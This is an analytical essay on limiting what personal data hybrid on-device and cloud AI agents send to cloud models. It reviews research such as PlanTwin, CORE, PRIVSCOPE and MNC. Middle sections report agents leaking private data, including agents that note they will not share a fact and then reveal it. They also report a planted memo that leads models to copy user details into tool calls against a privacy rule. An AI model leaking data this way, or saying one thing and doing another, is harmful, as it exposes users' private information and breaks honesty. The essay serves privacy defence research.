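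When the gate flags something, the user decides whether that part of the task runs on the Mac. The user can also send the flagged data to the cloud model anyway, as Voorhees (2026) notes in *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs*. According to Perplexity's website, which Hall quotes in *Perplexity launches privacy-minded ‘hybrid compute’ AI feature for Mac*, the software replaces names, addresses and account numbers with placeholders and restores them when the answer comes back. Business administrators can set one sensitivity policy for the whole organisation and see a full record of what leaves each device.

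The record is useful for checking afterwards what the provider received. But the classifier, like other redactors, goes by the type of data and doesn't account for what each subtask needs, and neither can a single policy for a whole organisation. In the dental search, replacing the home address with a placeholder would leave the cloud model with no place to search near.

A further problem is that tasks in Hybrid Compute start in the cloud, so the cloud model receives the request and decides how to divide it. The device can hold back a file, but it can't control how broad the subtask is. A related Perplexity product, released a week earlier on NVIDIA's DGX Spark computer, starts on the user's hardware and calls cloud models only with permission, according to MacTech. That is closer to the local controller in the dental example.

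Perplexity's website gives 24 GB of memory as the minimum for running the private steps locally and recommends 32 GB, which excludes many ordinary Macs. Neither the model card nor the fact sheet reports how often the classifier is wrong or how much the split lowers task success.

### Asking for candidates and choosing locally

Often the cloud model can supply public options and the device can use private facts to choose among them. In another of Perplexity's demonstrations, a cloud agent researched competitors' public prices for the owner of a pottery shop, and an agent on her Mac combined them with her customer interviews and revenue data. In the dental example, the cloud model returns a list of dentists, and the controller compares their free times with the calendar and removes the former dentist if the user doesn't want to go back. Neither the calendar nor the former dentist's name has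 to leave the device.

The controller can withhold more by asking for a longer list with more detail about each option. Suppose one in five local dentists takes the user's insurance. The controller withholds the carrier and asks which insurers each dentist accepts. If the list is random with respect to insurance, the chance that none of $n$ dentists takes the user's insurance is $0.8^n$, so the controller needs 14 dentists for a 95% chance of at least one match. The carrier stays on the device, but the answer is longer and the small model has more to check.

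This stops working when the private condition is rare. If one dentist in fifty met it, the controller would need 149 candidates for the same chance of finding a match. A patient who needs a dentist with experience of an unusual bleeding disorder will have to mention the disorder. Even for common conditions, a small model may misread a long list of insurance terms, so the search in the running example still names the insurance carrier and asks for a short list.

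### Letting the cloud plan without the files

Some jobs are hard because of the order of the steps, not because of any one step. For these, the cloud model may need to know what kinds of things are on the device without knowing what they contain. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PlanTwin*, built a program that sends a cloud planner a simplified description of the user's files and gets a plan in return. The device produces the description in four stages:

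1. Extraction works out what each object is (a document, a log, a configuration file), its rough role and what an agent could do with it. Fixed rules do this by default, and a small model can help.
2. Redaction removes names, file paths, passwords, keys and other identifiers, mostly by matching patterns.
3. Generalisation replaces exact values with coarse ones. A date becomes "today", "recent" or "stale", and a count becomes "one", "few" or "many".
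4. Schema projection writes what remains into a fixed set of fields. None of them holds free text, so there is nowhere to put a file name or a quotation.

In their example, a developer asks for a security review of the software's login module and a comparison with its payment module. The folder also contains live passwords and a history with the developers' names. The cloud planner receives two code objects labelled "authentication module" and "payment module", a third object marked as a container of secrets, and a few links among them. It replies with a list of steps, such as auditing both modules and comparing the findings. A gatekeeper program on the device checks each step against a list of permitted operations, runs it on the real files, and puts the result through stages 2 to 4 before the planner receives it.

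A planner that keeps asking questions could still build up a detailed picture of a file, so the gatekeeper also enforces a disclosure budget. Each field has a price in points according to how identifying Yu and colleagues think it is: 0.5 for the kind of object, 2 for its role, 1 for each tag describing its contents and 3 for each link to another object. The gatekeeper releases new fields about an object $o$ only if

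$$B(o) + \Delta(o) \le L(o)$$

where $B(o)$ is what the planner has already received about the object, $\Delta(o)$ is the price of the new fields and $L(o)$ is the object's limit. One of their sample records describes a requirements document. Its kind, role, sensitivity and age cost 4 points, its three content tags cost 3, and its two possible uses cost 1, for a total of 8. If the limit were 10, the gatekeeper could not also reveal that the document was linked to another file.

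To measure the loss in quality, Yu and colleagues wrote 60 tasks in ten areas of software and office work and planted secrets in the files. They scored each plan from 0 to 1 by comparing its operations with the expected ones, so a plan lost marks for missing or unnecessary steps.

| Cloud planner | Full files | Files after redaction | PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 |
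| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 |

PlanTwin let none of the planted secrets through, compared with 16.5% for redaction. Compared with sending the full files, PlanTwin lowered the score by 1–4% with three of the planners and by 17% with Gemini 3 Flash. Yu and colleagues put the loss of usefulness below 2.2%, but that figure compares the full pipeline with versions that skip a stage. The best local model scored 0.567 when planning alone.

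The score also covers only the plan, because it compares lists of operations. A step such as "audit the login module" is useless unless the device can carry it out, doing all the reading itself, and the score does not test whether it can.

Descriptions that contain no secrets can still reveal which file they describe. Yu and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries to match a description to the right file among 15 candidates. The attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time when given only the kind of object, 78.6% when also given the role, and 94.1% when given all the fields tested. The simulation applied no budget, so the result is a good argument for having one but doesn't measure how well the default budget protects anyone. A budget can also be too tight. Cutting it to a quarter of the default lowered the plan score with Kimi K2.5 from 0.801 to 0.513.

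They describe the choice of operations as a question of granularity, and the same trade-off applies to any subtask. The most useful operations lie between the very broad and the very narrow. If the planner can only order something like "process the project", the device does nearly all the reasoning and the cloud adds little. If it can order something like reading line 42 of a file, it has to make many requests, and each answer discloses a little more.

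This approach would not help much with booking the dentist. Planning the job is easy: find clinics, check the insurance, check the calendar, book. The hard part is finding the clinics, and the cloud model can't do that from a record that the device holds "an address" and "an insurance document".

### Sending part of the screen

An agent that operates a phone's apps for the user delegates a much smaller subtask, choosing the next tap. Agents that rely on a cloud model normally upload the whole screen each time, although the next tap usually depends on only a small part of it. *CORE* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to upload only the relevant part.

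The phone first divides the screen into blocks that follow the app's own layout. For each block, the local model suggests what the agent might do there, without repeating the block's contents. The cloud model picks the best suggestion or writes a better one. The local model then ranks the blocks by how useful each is likely to be for that step, and sends the top one. The cloud model chooses a button or field to use from this block. If it can't choose one, it requests the next block and considers the blocks together.

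Fan and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in the cloud on two public sets of phone tasks: DroidTask, with 143 tasks in basic apps such as the calendar and clock, and AndroidLab, with 98 harder tasks in apps such as maps and Zoom. With Gemma 2-9B as the local model, the results were:

| | DroidTask | AndroidLab |
|---|---|---|
| Success, GPT-4o with the full screen | 74.1% | 44.9% |
| Success, CORE | 69.2% | 37.8% |
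| Success, local model alone | 32.9% | 17.3% |
| Fewer screen elements uploaded | 55.6% | 35.0% |
| Fewer sensitive elements uploaded | 70.5% | 38.8% |

On AndroidLab, Qwen 2.5-7B was a better partner, raising success to 41.8% and cutting uploaded elements by 30.0%. All these models date from 2024, so the success rates are low by current standards, but comparing the arrangements is still informative.

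When the agent created a calendar event, the phone uploaded the part of the screen for the new event but not the existing appointments. When the agent changed a contact's phone number, the contact's email address and birthday stayed on the phone. But in AndroidLab, the number of uploaded elements related to finance and security fell only from 102 to 90, perhaps because the tasks were often about those elements.

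The figures for uploaded elements probably make CORE look slightly better than it is. Fan and colleagues counted only the steps at which CORE and GPT-4o alone made the same decision on the same screen. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out the steps at which CORE went wrong, when it may have uploaded extra blocks. CORE also took about one and a half times as long as GPT-4o alone.

The cloud model's requests for more blocks were essential. When Fan and colleagues disabled them, success on DroidTask fell from 69.2% to 36.4%, little better than the local model alone. The requests also give the cloud model control over how much it receives. An honest-but-curious provider would not abuse this control, but a dishonest one could keep requesting blocks until it had the whole screen. A limit on the number of blocks, like the budget in *PlanTwin*, would contain that risk but lower the success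 rate somewhat.

CORE leaves the rest of the payload unchanged. At every step the cloud model receives the user's instruction, the list of earlier actions and the local model's suggestions, from which it can infer roughly what is on the screen. If the instruction is "tell my physiotherapist I'll be late", the provider learns about the physiotherapy however small the block is. To prevent that, the controller would have to disguise the task.

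### Writing the subtask down

The studies suggest testing how well the local model does the job alone before choosing any of these cuts. On the PUPA queries, it did nearly as well as GPT-4o, and splitting the work made the answers worse. On DroidTask, it failed two-thirds of the tasks, and splitting the work more than doubled its success rate. Delegation is worth the loss of privacy only where the local model falls far short alone, as it did on DroidTask.

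Where there is such a gap, the controller should write down the subtask before it gathers any context. It can do so in five steps:

1. Start from the user's request alone, with the profile, calendar and task history closed. Otherwise the subtask tends to grow to fit whatever the device has stored.
2. State what the cloud model must return, and in what form. "Help with the dentist" is too vague to rule anything out.
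3. State what the device will do itself, so that nobody can justify an item by its use in a later step.
4. Add a test of success that the device can apply to the answer.
5. Try a narrower version. Keep it if the device can still finish the job and the total disclosed, over all delegations and to all recipients, goes down.

For the dental search, the reduced subtask might be: "List up to ten dentists in a given area who accept a given insurer and can see a patient with tooth pain on an evening this week. Do not choose, contact or book." The answer passes if at least three of the dentists meet every condition. The area and insurer are still blank because the controller has not yet decided how specific to make them.

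## Deciding whether each item is needed

The draft payload for the dental search still contains ten items, most of which the controller added from its own records. Seeam and colleagues split the sorting between a language model and ordinary code. The model recommends sending or withholding each item. The code can then change a recommendation from send to withhold, but not the reverse.

### Listing the items

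A payload is running text, so a program first has to find the items in it. Seeam and colleagues use three layers, starting with the most reliable:

1. **Profile matching.** The program searches the payload for exact copies of values in the user's stored profile. In the dental draft this finds the home address, the insurance carrier, the member number and the date of birth.
2. **Fixed patterns.** Rules pick out strings with a regular shape, such as email addresses, phone numbers, dates and times. "Thursday at 17:30" is one.
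3. **Language parsing.** A general-purpose parser called spaCy searches the remaining text for symptoms, provider names, kinds of service, availability and preferences. It has to find the tooth pain, "after work this week", the physiotherapy, the former dentist's name and the worry about cost.

The order matters for values like the member number. Insurers format these numbers differently and a parser has no category for them, but a comparison with the profile finds the number whatever its format.

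Each item $u$ then becomes a record with four fields:

$$u = \langle id,\ v,\ T,\ src \rangle$$

Here $id$ is a local label, $v$ the value, $T$ the type and $src$ the origin. The origin is "request" if the item comes from what the user just asked, and "working state" if it matches something in the profile or the task history. It is "unknown" if the controller wrote the item and the program can't trace it to a passage in either.

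At this point, contact details, account identifiers, payment details and login details move from the list to the binding table, which holds exact values and stays on the device. No model judges whether they are needed. This sorts items by type, as a redactor does, but that is reasonable for values a search so rarely needs. Seeam and colleagues exclude delegations that do need an exact identifier, which would include a request to check the status of an insurance claim.

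One weakness of the list is that anything the three layers fail to recognise stays in what Seeam and colleagues call the residual scaffold, the leftover wording from which the program later rebuilds the payload. Suppose the controller had added that the user "has put this off since the divorce". If no layer lists that phrase, it goes to the cloud with the rest of the scaffold without anyone judging whether it is needed. Seeam and colleagues leave implicit and domain-specific phrases to future work. Until someone solves that problem, a safer design would discard the draft's wording and put the approved items into the blanks of the written subtask.

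Tracing is the other weak point. The user wrote "My tooth hurts" and the draft has "tooth pain". A program that only compares strings could label this item unknown and would then withhold the reason for the search. The controller could avoid this by recording where each item came from when it adds the item, so that no later program has to work it out from the text.

### One judgement, then three guards

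The program next sends the whole list to the local model in a single call, and the model returns a role and a confidence score for each item. The role is "cloud" if leaving the item out would make the search less useful, and "local" if the item has no function in this delegation. A "cloud" role means only that the item is needed, and doesn't yet allow its exact value to be released.

The model judges the items together, so when two can substitute for each other, such as "after work this week" and the Thursday slot, it can keep one instead of dropping both.

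Three guards, written in code, then check the model's answers:

$$\mathrm{role}(u) = \begin{cases} \text{local} & \text{if the answer is malformed or its confidence is low} \\ \text{local} & \text{if } src = \text{unknown} \\ \text{local} & \text{if } src = \text{working state and the request does not explicitly depend on } u \\ \text{the model's answer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first guard exists because small models often fail to follow an output format. *Less Is More* (2026) describes five days of adding small language models to an Android game, and the first failure it lists is output in the wrong format. The developers started with one method for parsing the models' answers and ended with five. A privacy program needs a rule for answers that still don't parse, and treating them as "local" prevents a garbled reply from releasing anything.

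The second guard blocks every item of unknown origin, however confident the model is. The controller inferred or composed these items, so there is no evidence that the user stated them or wanted to share them.

The third guard covers carryover and the profile. An item from working state may go to the cloud only if the current request explicitly depends on it, for example because the user asks to reuse, avoid, compare with or continue something from before. Items from the request itself are exempt from this test because the user has just chosen to mention them, so the model only has to judge that the search requires them.

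### Why being on topic is not enough

Seeam and colleagues add that sharing a topic with the request does not count as explicit dependence. This rules out the most obvious way to choose from a user's history, picking the entries most similar to the request. In the dental payload, the former dentist's name is probably the item most similar to "find me a dentist", but the search doesn't need it. The search does need the insurance carrier's name, even though that name may have nothing to do with teeth.

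An experiment on a related problem shows how poorly similarity can predict whether an item is needed. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) studied which stored memories an assistant should give a model before it answers, with the aim of preventing bad answers rather than protecting privacy. In one of their examples, a stored memory records that the user has owned bitcoin since 2013. This is useful if the user asks how to buy bitcoin, because it suggests that the explanation can skip the basics. If the user asks what to invest in, the memory is still on topic, but it does not show that bitcoin would be a good investment or even that the user wants more of it.

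Liu and Ding tested this on 300 questions with objectively correct answers, where a stored preference could distort the answer. With every retrieved memory in the prompt, the model adopted the misconception 45.2% of the time. Filtering memories by their relevance to the question left the rate at 45.5%. Liu and Ding's own method, which works much like the one in *PRIVSCOPE*, lowered it to 20.4%. A single model call describes all the memories, for example as beliefs or verified facts, and fixed code then decides which to admit.

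In a further test, each method could admit only as many memories as Liu and Ding's did. Picking the most relevant memories gave a failure rate of 44.3%, compared with 31.7% for picking at random, because the harmful memories were on topic. Liu and Ding's method did not beat the alternatives on their other test set, so the size of its advantage depends on the task. But the result is good evidence that a relevant memory can be unnecessary, which is most likely when it carries over from a similar earlier task.

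### Why the default is to withhold

When it is unclear whether an item is needed, all three guards keep it on the device. The argument for this is that withholding a needed item is easier to correct than sending an unneeded one. If the controller withholds the carrier and the list comes back useless, it can add the carrier and ask again, but it can't take back the physiotherapy schedule once it has sent it.

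A small calculation shows how cautious the controller should be. Let $p$ be the probability that the search needs an item, $c$ the cost of a failed search and a second call, and $h$ the harm of exposing an item for no reason. Sending is better than withholding when $p\,c > (1-p)\,h$, which gives

$$p > \frac{h}{h + c}$$

If an unnecessary exposure is four times as bad as a wasted call, the controller should send an item only when it is more than 80% sure that the search needs it. The threshold can be much lower for an item whose exposure would do little harm. The calculation assumes that the model's confidence is a sound estimate of $p$, which is doubtful for a small model. It also assumes that the controller will notice when a search has failed, which is why the written subtask includes a test of success.

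Computer security has long used the same default, known as the principle of least privilege, under which a program should get only the access its task requires and lose any extra access when the task ends. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) applies the principle to agents by placing a separate data minimiser between an agent's long-term memory and the agents it creates for particular tasks.

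*PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should ignore what they remember, describes the simplest design, used in many deployed systems, in which the software puts the user's entire stored memory into the prompt with each new question. Every stored fact is then in the payload, whether or not it is relevant, unless something removes it.

### The ten decisions

Applied to the dental search, the procedure passes four items and keeps six on the device.

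| Item | Origin | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth pain | Request | Goes on | Clinics differ in whether they can see someone in pain at short notice |
| After work this week | Request | Goes on | The cloud model has to look for evening appointments |
| Home address | Working state (profile) | Goes on | The request depends on it through "near home" |
| Insurance carrier | Working state (profile) | Goes on | The request depends on it through "my insurance" |
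| Insurance member number | Working state (profile) | Stays | It is an account identifier, useful only for the booking |
| Date of birth | Working state (profile) | Stays | No dentist appears on or drops off the list because of it |
| Free slot, Thursday at 17:30 | Working state (calendar) | Stays | The request already limits the time, and the device can compare the slot with the answers |
| Weekly physiotherapy | Working state (earlier task) | Stays | It affects only which evenings are free, which the device can check |
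| A former dentist's name | Working state (earlier task) | Stays | The user did not ask to return to this dentist or to avoid them |
| "Worried about cost" | Unknown | Stays | The controller guessed it |

Several of these decisions would change with the wording of the request. If the user had written "not the dentist I saw last year", the request would explicitly depend on the former dentist's name, and the third guard would let the name through. The model could still assign the name a local role, since the device can remove one name from a list itself. If the user had written "somewhere cheap", the cost would be part of the request and the search would need it.

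The home address and the carrier pass only because the user wrote "near home" and "my insurance". If the request had been "Find me a dentist, my tooth hurts", the third guard, read strictly, would block both items, and the cloud model would have to search for a dentist without knowing where the user lives. Seeam and colleagues' pseudocode gives this check the subtask as well as the request, so a designer could count a blank in the written subtask, such as "in a given area", as explicit dependence.

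That keeps the location in, but it means placing some trust in the controller, which writes the subtask. A careless controller could write "for a patient with a given medical history" and so authorise itself to send the history. This is another reason for the controller to write the subtask without looking at the profile or the task history.

Several checks protect the date of birth. If the program treats it as an identifier, it goes into the binding table and never reaches the model. If the pattern rules list it as an ordinary date, the model should give it a local role. If the model gets that wrong, the third guard still catches it because nothing in the request refers to the user's age. "Worried about cost" is less protected because it stays on the device only if the parser recognises it as an item.

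The guards don't protect against over-removal. The code can't change "local" to "cloud", so if the model wrongly classifies the carrier as unnecessary for the search, the carrier stays on the device and the user gets a poor list.

### Why the controller should not police itself

An extra check is useful because models that are good at completing tasks are often poor at leaving things out. Instructing the controller to include only what the cloud model needs would be simpler and faster, since the controller already has the request, the subtask and information about the user, but it would rely on the controller to leave out the rest.

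*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 computer-use agents, which operate ordinary apps on a user's behalf, on 117 everyday requests. Each test used a simulated workspace with six apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a to-do list. The agent could see some items that its output had to include and others that it had to leave out. A run counted as a leak if the output included even one item that it had to leave out.

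Some agents avoided leaks by refusing to do the task, so Goel and Gurevych adjusted for this. If $L$ is the share of scenarios with a leak and $R$ the share that the agent refused, the adjusted rate is

$$L_{\mathrm{eng}} = \frac{L}{1 - R}$$

GPT-5.4, for example, leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios, but it refused 41.9% of them, so its adjusted rate was 32.4%.

Six agents included all the required items in more than three-quarters of scenarios. Among those six, the adjusted leak rate ranged from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the best of all 15 agents at including the required items. A developer can therefore learn very little about how much a controller discloses from its success at tasks.

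The recipients in this study were people, such as colleagues and managers, who received a message, note or calendar event. Different norms apply when a cloud model receives a payload. The absolute rates are also too high to apply to ordinary use, because an automated search picked the scenarios for their ability to make other models leak. The comparison between agents is more informative, because they all faced the same scenarios.

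A local controller that builds a payload from a profile and a task history could easily make many of these mistakes. In one run, the user wanted to send Nora a quick status update with the remaining items on a to-do list. Claude Opus 4.7, the most careful agent in the study, sent her all twelve, including the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner. It had the list open, and the request didn't say which items Nora should see.

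Models behave no better when the recipient is software. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested what five model configurations from DeepSeek and Anthropic put into calls to third-party tools. Each model had to draft a product offer and had a made-up user's age, gender, income bracket and occupation in its context. In most sessions, a planted memo claimed that the offer required these details. The models copied at least one of them into the call in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions, depending on the configuration.

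The prompt contained a privacy rule in 90 of the 120 sessions, and the models broke it in 40 of those. Under the strictest version of the rule, neither DeepSeek model leaked anything, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. In the sessions with leaks, the models revealed an average of 3.25 of the four details.

These figures measure how models respond to pressure, not how often they leak in normal use, and planted text of this kind is outside Seeam and colleagues' threat model. Dong and colleagues also captured the calls on their own machine, so no tool received anything. Their more general point still applies to a local controller. Permission to read a fact does not include permission to send it, and most agents do not enforce this distinction.

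A better grasp of privacy may not fix this, because models often leak facts that they have correctly identified as private. *AgentTell* (2026) examined browser agents that had learned something about a user on one site and then moved to another. In 1,383 sessions, the agent wrote in its notes that it would not share the information, but it revealed the information anyway in 784 of them (56.7%). In one case, Claude noted that it was moving on without sharing the user's subscription plan with the new site, and then opened the help page for that plan.

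*MPCI-Bench* (2026) found a similar gap with images. Qwen3-VL-30B was good at recognising when sharing an image would be inappropriate, yet shared one in over 90% of the cases where it should not have. *Privacy in Action* (2025) reports that earlier work found the same gap between choosing a correct answer and producing one, in areas including factual questions and ethical reasoning. If models judge better than they act, it makes sense to ask the model only for its judgement and have code act on it.

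Better instructions reduce leaks. Goel and Gurevych had three of their agents name the recipient, and what would be appropriate for that recipient, before writing anything. The average adjusted leak rate fell from 51.7% to 16.2%, and the agents also completed more of the tasks. A controller should receive such an instruction, but the remaining leak rate is too high for it to be the only protection.

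A separate checker can also remove content the task needs if it doesn't know what the task is. Goel and Gurevych tried a second model that redacted each message before it went out, without telling it what the message was for. Leaks fell from 37.7% of scenarios to 10.2%, but the share of messages with all the required content also fell, from 63.3% to 22.5%. The judging model in *PRIVSCOPE* avoids this problem because it receives the request and the subtask along with the list.

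The idea of separating the two jobs is older than hybrid agents. *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) used one model to select the data the user's task required, and a second model, which saw only that selection, to talk to outsiders. When an outsider tried to trick a single Gemini Ultra agent by misrepresenting the situation, the share of private data it protected dropped from 94% to 45%. The divided design protected 97%, because the model talking to the outsider didn't have the rest of the data. If the situation really changed, the system had to ask the user before releasing more.

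The separation in *PRIVSCOPE* is weaker than this. To save memory and time, the same small model builds the payload and later judges it, so it may repeat its own mistakes. When judging, however, the model answers a narrow question in a fixed format, and code makes the final decision.

A small model trained only for this judgment could do better than a prompted general-purpose model. In *MINIM*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one to filter the web pages that an agent sends to a remote server. It gives each page element a score from 0 to 10 for how much the task needs it and another for how sensitive it is. A fixed rule then removes any element with a need score below 1, replaces the sensitive values in needed elements with placeholders, and keeps the rest. On 662 test cases, the filter let through 10.1% of the unneeded sensitive content, weighted by sensitivity and length. General-purpose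 models prompted to give the same two scores let through 19.4% to 31.2%.

Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model in the comparison, was the worst of those, so choosing a bigger judge would not have helped. The filter kept 94.9% of the elements the task depended on, about as many as the other models kept. But it had the advantage of training on pages and tasks like those in the test, with labels from the same scheme. A judge for a personal assistant would face a much wider range of requests.

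### Writing the permitted disclosures in advance

All of these methods rely on a model to decide what a task needs, and nobody knows how to do that reliably. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) and *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting* (2025) both list this as an unsolved problem of data minimisation, and the latter's tests found that models predict the minimum poorly. Even a large model can be too permissive. When Liu and Ding gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro memories that it should have restricted in that situation, it denied only 8% of them and passed 56% as ordinary context. Liu and Ding could not rule out that some of the labels were ambiguous.

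An alternative is to have developers do most of the deciding beforehand. In Minimum-Necessary Communication, which Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) present in *MNC*, the developer of an application supplies a finite set of possible disclosures, a check on whether a disclosure is sufficient for the task, and a way of estimating its risk. The system discards every candidate that breaks the rules or doesn't suffice and then picks the least risky of the rest:

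$$d^* = \arg\min_{d \in D_c} \mathcal{R}(d;\, H, Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{valid}_c(d) = 1,\ \ \mathrm{need}(d, p, r) = 1$$

$D_c$ is the set of candidates, $\mathcal{R}$ is the estimated risk, $H$ is the record of earlier disclosures, and $Z$ is what is already public. The function $\mathrm{valid}_c$ checks the candidate against a contract $c$, and $\mathrm{need}$ checks that the candidate is enough for recipient $r$ to achieve purpose $p$. The contract specifies the purpose, the recipient, the permitted fields, how long the disclosure remains valid, where it may go next, and whether anyone may store it.

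Xu and colleagues give the example of scheduling a meeting. One agent knows when a user is busy and why, and a coordinating agent needs a time that works. The first agent could send a full explanation of the user's availability, a redacted summary, a statement that a given slot is possible, or one selected slot. The contract permits only the last two, so the coordinator gets a time without learning that the user has a medical appointment.

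For the dental search, a developer might write four candidates:

- A: the kind of care and an area
- B: the same, plus the symptom and the times that suit
- C: the same as B, plus the insurance carrier
- D: the same as C, plus the name of a practice to include or avoid

The request mentions insurance, so A and B fail the sufficiency check. C and D both pass, and the system picks C because it reveals less. The result is the same four items as before, but no candidate has a place for the physiotherapy or the worry about cost, so neither could be sent even if a model rated them as certainly necessary for the search. There is also no leftover wording that could contain a stray remark.

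Xu and colleagues tested the method on groups of agents that had to coordinate while each held private information. They ran 200 scenarios on each of three small open models and measured how much more accurately an attacker could guess a private fact after reading the agents' internal messages as well as the final result. The messages raised the attacker's accuracy by 32.6 percentage points when the agents shared everything, but by only 3.5 points with the basic version of the method. Task success also rose, from 37.3% to 56.7%, perhaps because the small models had less text to misread.

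Most of the privacy gain seems to come from restricting the form of the message. A comparison system that could send only short fixed receipts also held the attacker's advantage to 3.5 points, although it completed slightly fewer tasks. A version of the method that also kept a running budget for all disclosures reduced the advantage to 2.6 points, but task success fell to 47.3%.

There is also some evidence for letting code assemble the message. In a smaller test with 50 scenarios, models that wrote the permitted message freely met the task's requirements only 64% of the time, because they made mistakes in formatting and in copying values. Messages that code built from the same permitted fields met the requirements 100% of the time. The researchers' matcher detected no leaks with either method.

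The recipients in these experiments were other agents, tools, logs and memory, all inside a system that the developer controlled. One of the method's main attractions is that the contract stays attached to each disclosure, so a monitor can block later forwarding or storage. With the same message text, this reduced forbidden uses from 99.9% of attempts to 0.4%. Nothing on the user's device can block those uses once the payload is on a provider's servers, so for cloud delegation the useful part of the method is choosing what to send.

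"Minimum" in this method means the least risky candidate on the developer's list. If the developer didn't write a less revealing one, the system can't create it. A request can also need something that no candidate includes. For example, a user who is terrified of dentists might ask for one who offers sedation, but none of the four candidates has a field for that. The developer could add a free-text field for special requirements, but any information could then end up in it.

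When no candidate is acceptable, the system can hand the private part of the work to a trusted program, decline the task or ask the user. Xu and colleagues tested this on 400 cases, some of which had no safe candidate. Sharing everything completed 86.5% of the cases and exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. The basic method reduced exposure to 4.2%, but it completed 68.4% and declined 22.8%. With a trusted program available, the system completed 80.4% and exposed forbidden information in 1.6%. A local agent's controller is already such a program, because it can do the private part of the work on the device.

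Bagdasarian and colleagues argued in 2024 that hand-written tables of what is private in each context would not scale, because both the contexts and the kinds of data keep growing. This objection is strong against any attempt to cover everything people ask of an assistant, but weaker for the few subtasks that come up all the time, such as finding a clinic, a restaurant or a flight. It seems better to use written candidates for those subtasks and a model's judgement with the three guards for everything else.

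### What the user did not mention

Neither approach deals well with a fact from an earlier task that the search needs and the user didn't think to repeat. Suppose the dental patient uses a wheelchair, which the agent knows because it once booked a step-free hotel room. The request doesn't mention access. A model might well judge that the search needs the information, but the third guard would keep it on the device because the request doesn't explicitly depend on it. A developer's candidates would include it only if the developer had thought of it.

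The failure could also go unnoticed. The controller based its success test on the request alone, so a list of dentists who take the insurance and have evening appointments would pass even if all their offices were up a flight of stairs.

Liu and Ding's experiments suggest how common such losses might be. On 300 questions where the assistant should have used a stored preference, it failed to do so 14.7% of the time when all the retrieved memories were in the prompt. With their two methods of selecting memories, the failure rate rose to 20.0% and 22.3%. The second method let constraints and current preferences through when their status was uncertain, so a lenient rule for constraints did not prevent the problem. The experiments did not test what a device discloses when it delegates a task, but a stricter filter is likely to cause similar losses there.

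The device can handle some of these cases without sending anything about the user. If the controller asks for access information in every clinic search, for every user, the question reveals nothing about this patient, and the device can remove unsuitable clinics itself. For a rarer need, the controller can ask the user, "Should I mention that you use a wheelchair?" If the user says yes, the fact becomes part of the current request and the guard no longer blocks it. The controller must ask only about facts that could change the answer, because a user who sees such a question before every search will soon agree to all of them without reading.

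## Choosing how specific each item should be

Four items in the dental payload passed the necessity decision: the tooth pain, "after work this week", the home address and the insurance carrier. The controller still has to decide how specific to make each one.

Seeam and colleagues treat the granularity decision as choosing a rung on a ladder. Each type of item has an ordered list of forms, from the coarsest acceptable one to the finest, which is usually the exact value. They fix the ladders for places and times in advance:

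- **Location:** region, city, neighbourhood, exact address
- **Date:** month, week, range of days, exact date
- **Time:** part of the day, block of hours, time window, exact time

Symptoms, services and preferences have no standard levels of specificity, so the local model creates them for each item as it edits the payload. For the toothache, one example runs from "health concern" through "dental concern" to "tooth pain". Some items are useful at only one level. "A large insurer" would not help anyone find a dentist who accepts a particular carrier, so the local model sends the carrier's name unchanged.

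### The least specific message that works

Let $k_i$ be the rung for item $i$, counting up from 0 at the coarsest. The ideal choice of rungs is then

$$\mathbf{k}^* = \arg\min_{\mathbf{k}} \sum_i k_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Succ}\big(\widehat{P}(\mathbf{k})\big) = 1$$

where $\widehat{P}(\mathbf{k})$ is the payload written at those rungs. $\mathrm{Succ}$ equals 1 if the device can turn the cloud model's answer into a usable result. Of all the versions of the message that would work, the controller should send the one with the lowest total.

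The total is a crude measure of privacy because it counts every step equally. Suppose a region has 5 million people, the city 500,000, the neighbourhood 10,000 and the house three. The step from region to city narrows the field by a factor of 10, and the step from neighbourhood to address by a factor of more than 3,000, but each adds 1 to the total. The total is also the same whether the request names the neighbourhood or the symptom, although most users would care which one the provider learned. A designer could weight each step differently, but would then have to choose the weights.

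The larger problem is that the controller can't solve the formula when it has to choose a version, because the device can learn whether a version works only by sending it to the cloud model and checking the response. With four rungs each for place, date and time of day, and three for the symptom, the dental search has 192 possible versions. Trying them on the user's real data would disclose more than using the best version could keep private.

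### Calibrating the rungs in advance

Seeam and colleagues therefore move the trial and error to an earlier stage, which they call offline calibration. For each pair of task type and item type, such as clinic search and location, the designer runs representative tasks against the cloud model, starting at the coarsest rung and moving to finer ones until the answers are usable. The type of failure shows which item needs more detail. If the clinics are too spread out, the location was too broad, and if none has a suitable opening, the date or time was too broad. The designer records the coarsest rung that worked, and from then on the controller looks it up and sends a single message.

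Calibration takes many calls to the cloud model, but it happens only once per type of task, and it exposes no real person's information if the tasks are invented. Writing the coarser forms adds little time at run time. It took about a quarter to a third of the program's processing time, which averaged 3.1 seconds on a laptop with the default local model.

The weakness is that one recorded rung has to serve everyone who runs that type of task. A neighbourhood in a large city may have thirty dentists, while a village may have none. Naming the village also reveals more about the user, since it may have only 200 residents. Recording a quantity might work better, such as "an area with at least 20,000 residents", and the device could find such an area from a stored map. The designer must also decide how often a rung has to work. If it must work on every representative task, everyone has to disclose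 as much as the hardest task requires, but if it only has to work on most, some users will get a poor list.

### The rungs for the dental search

The city is probably too coarse a substitute for the home address. The written subtask requires at least three suitable dentists. If a quarter of the city's dentists are "near home", ten drawn at random would include at least three nearby ones only 47% of the time. Sending the neighbourhood avoids this problem, and the device can then rank the results by distance from the exact address.

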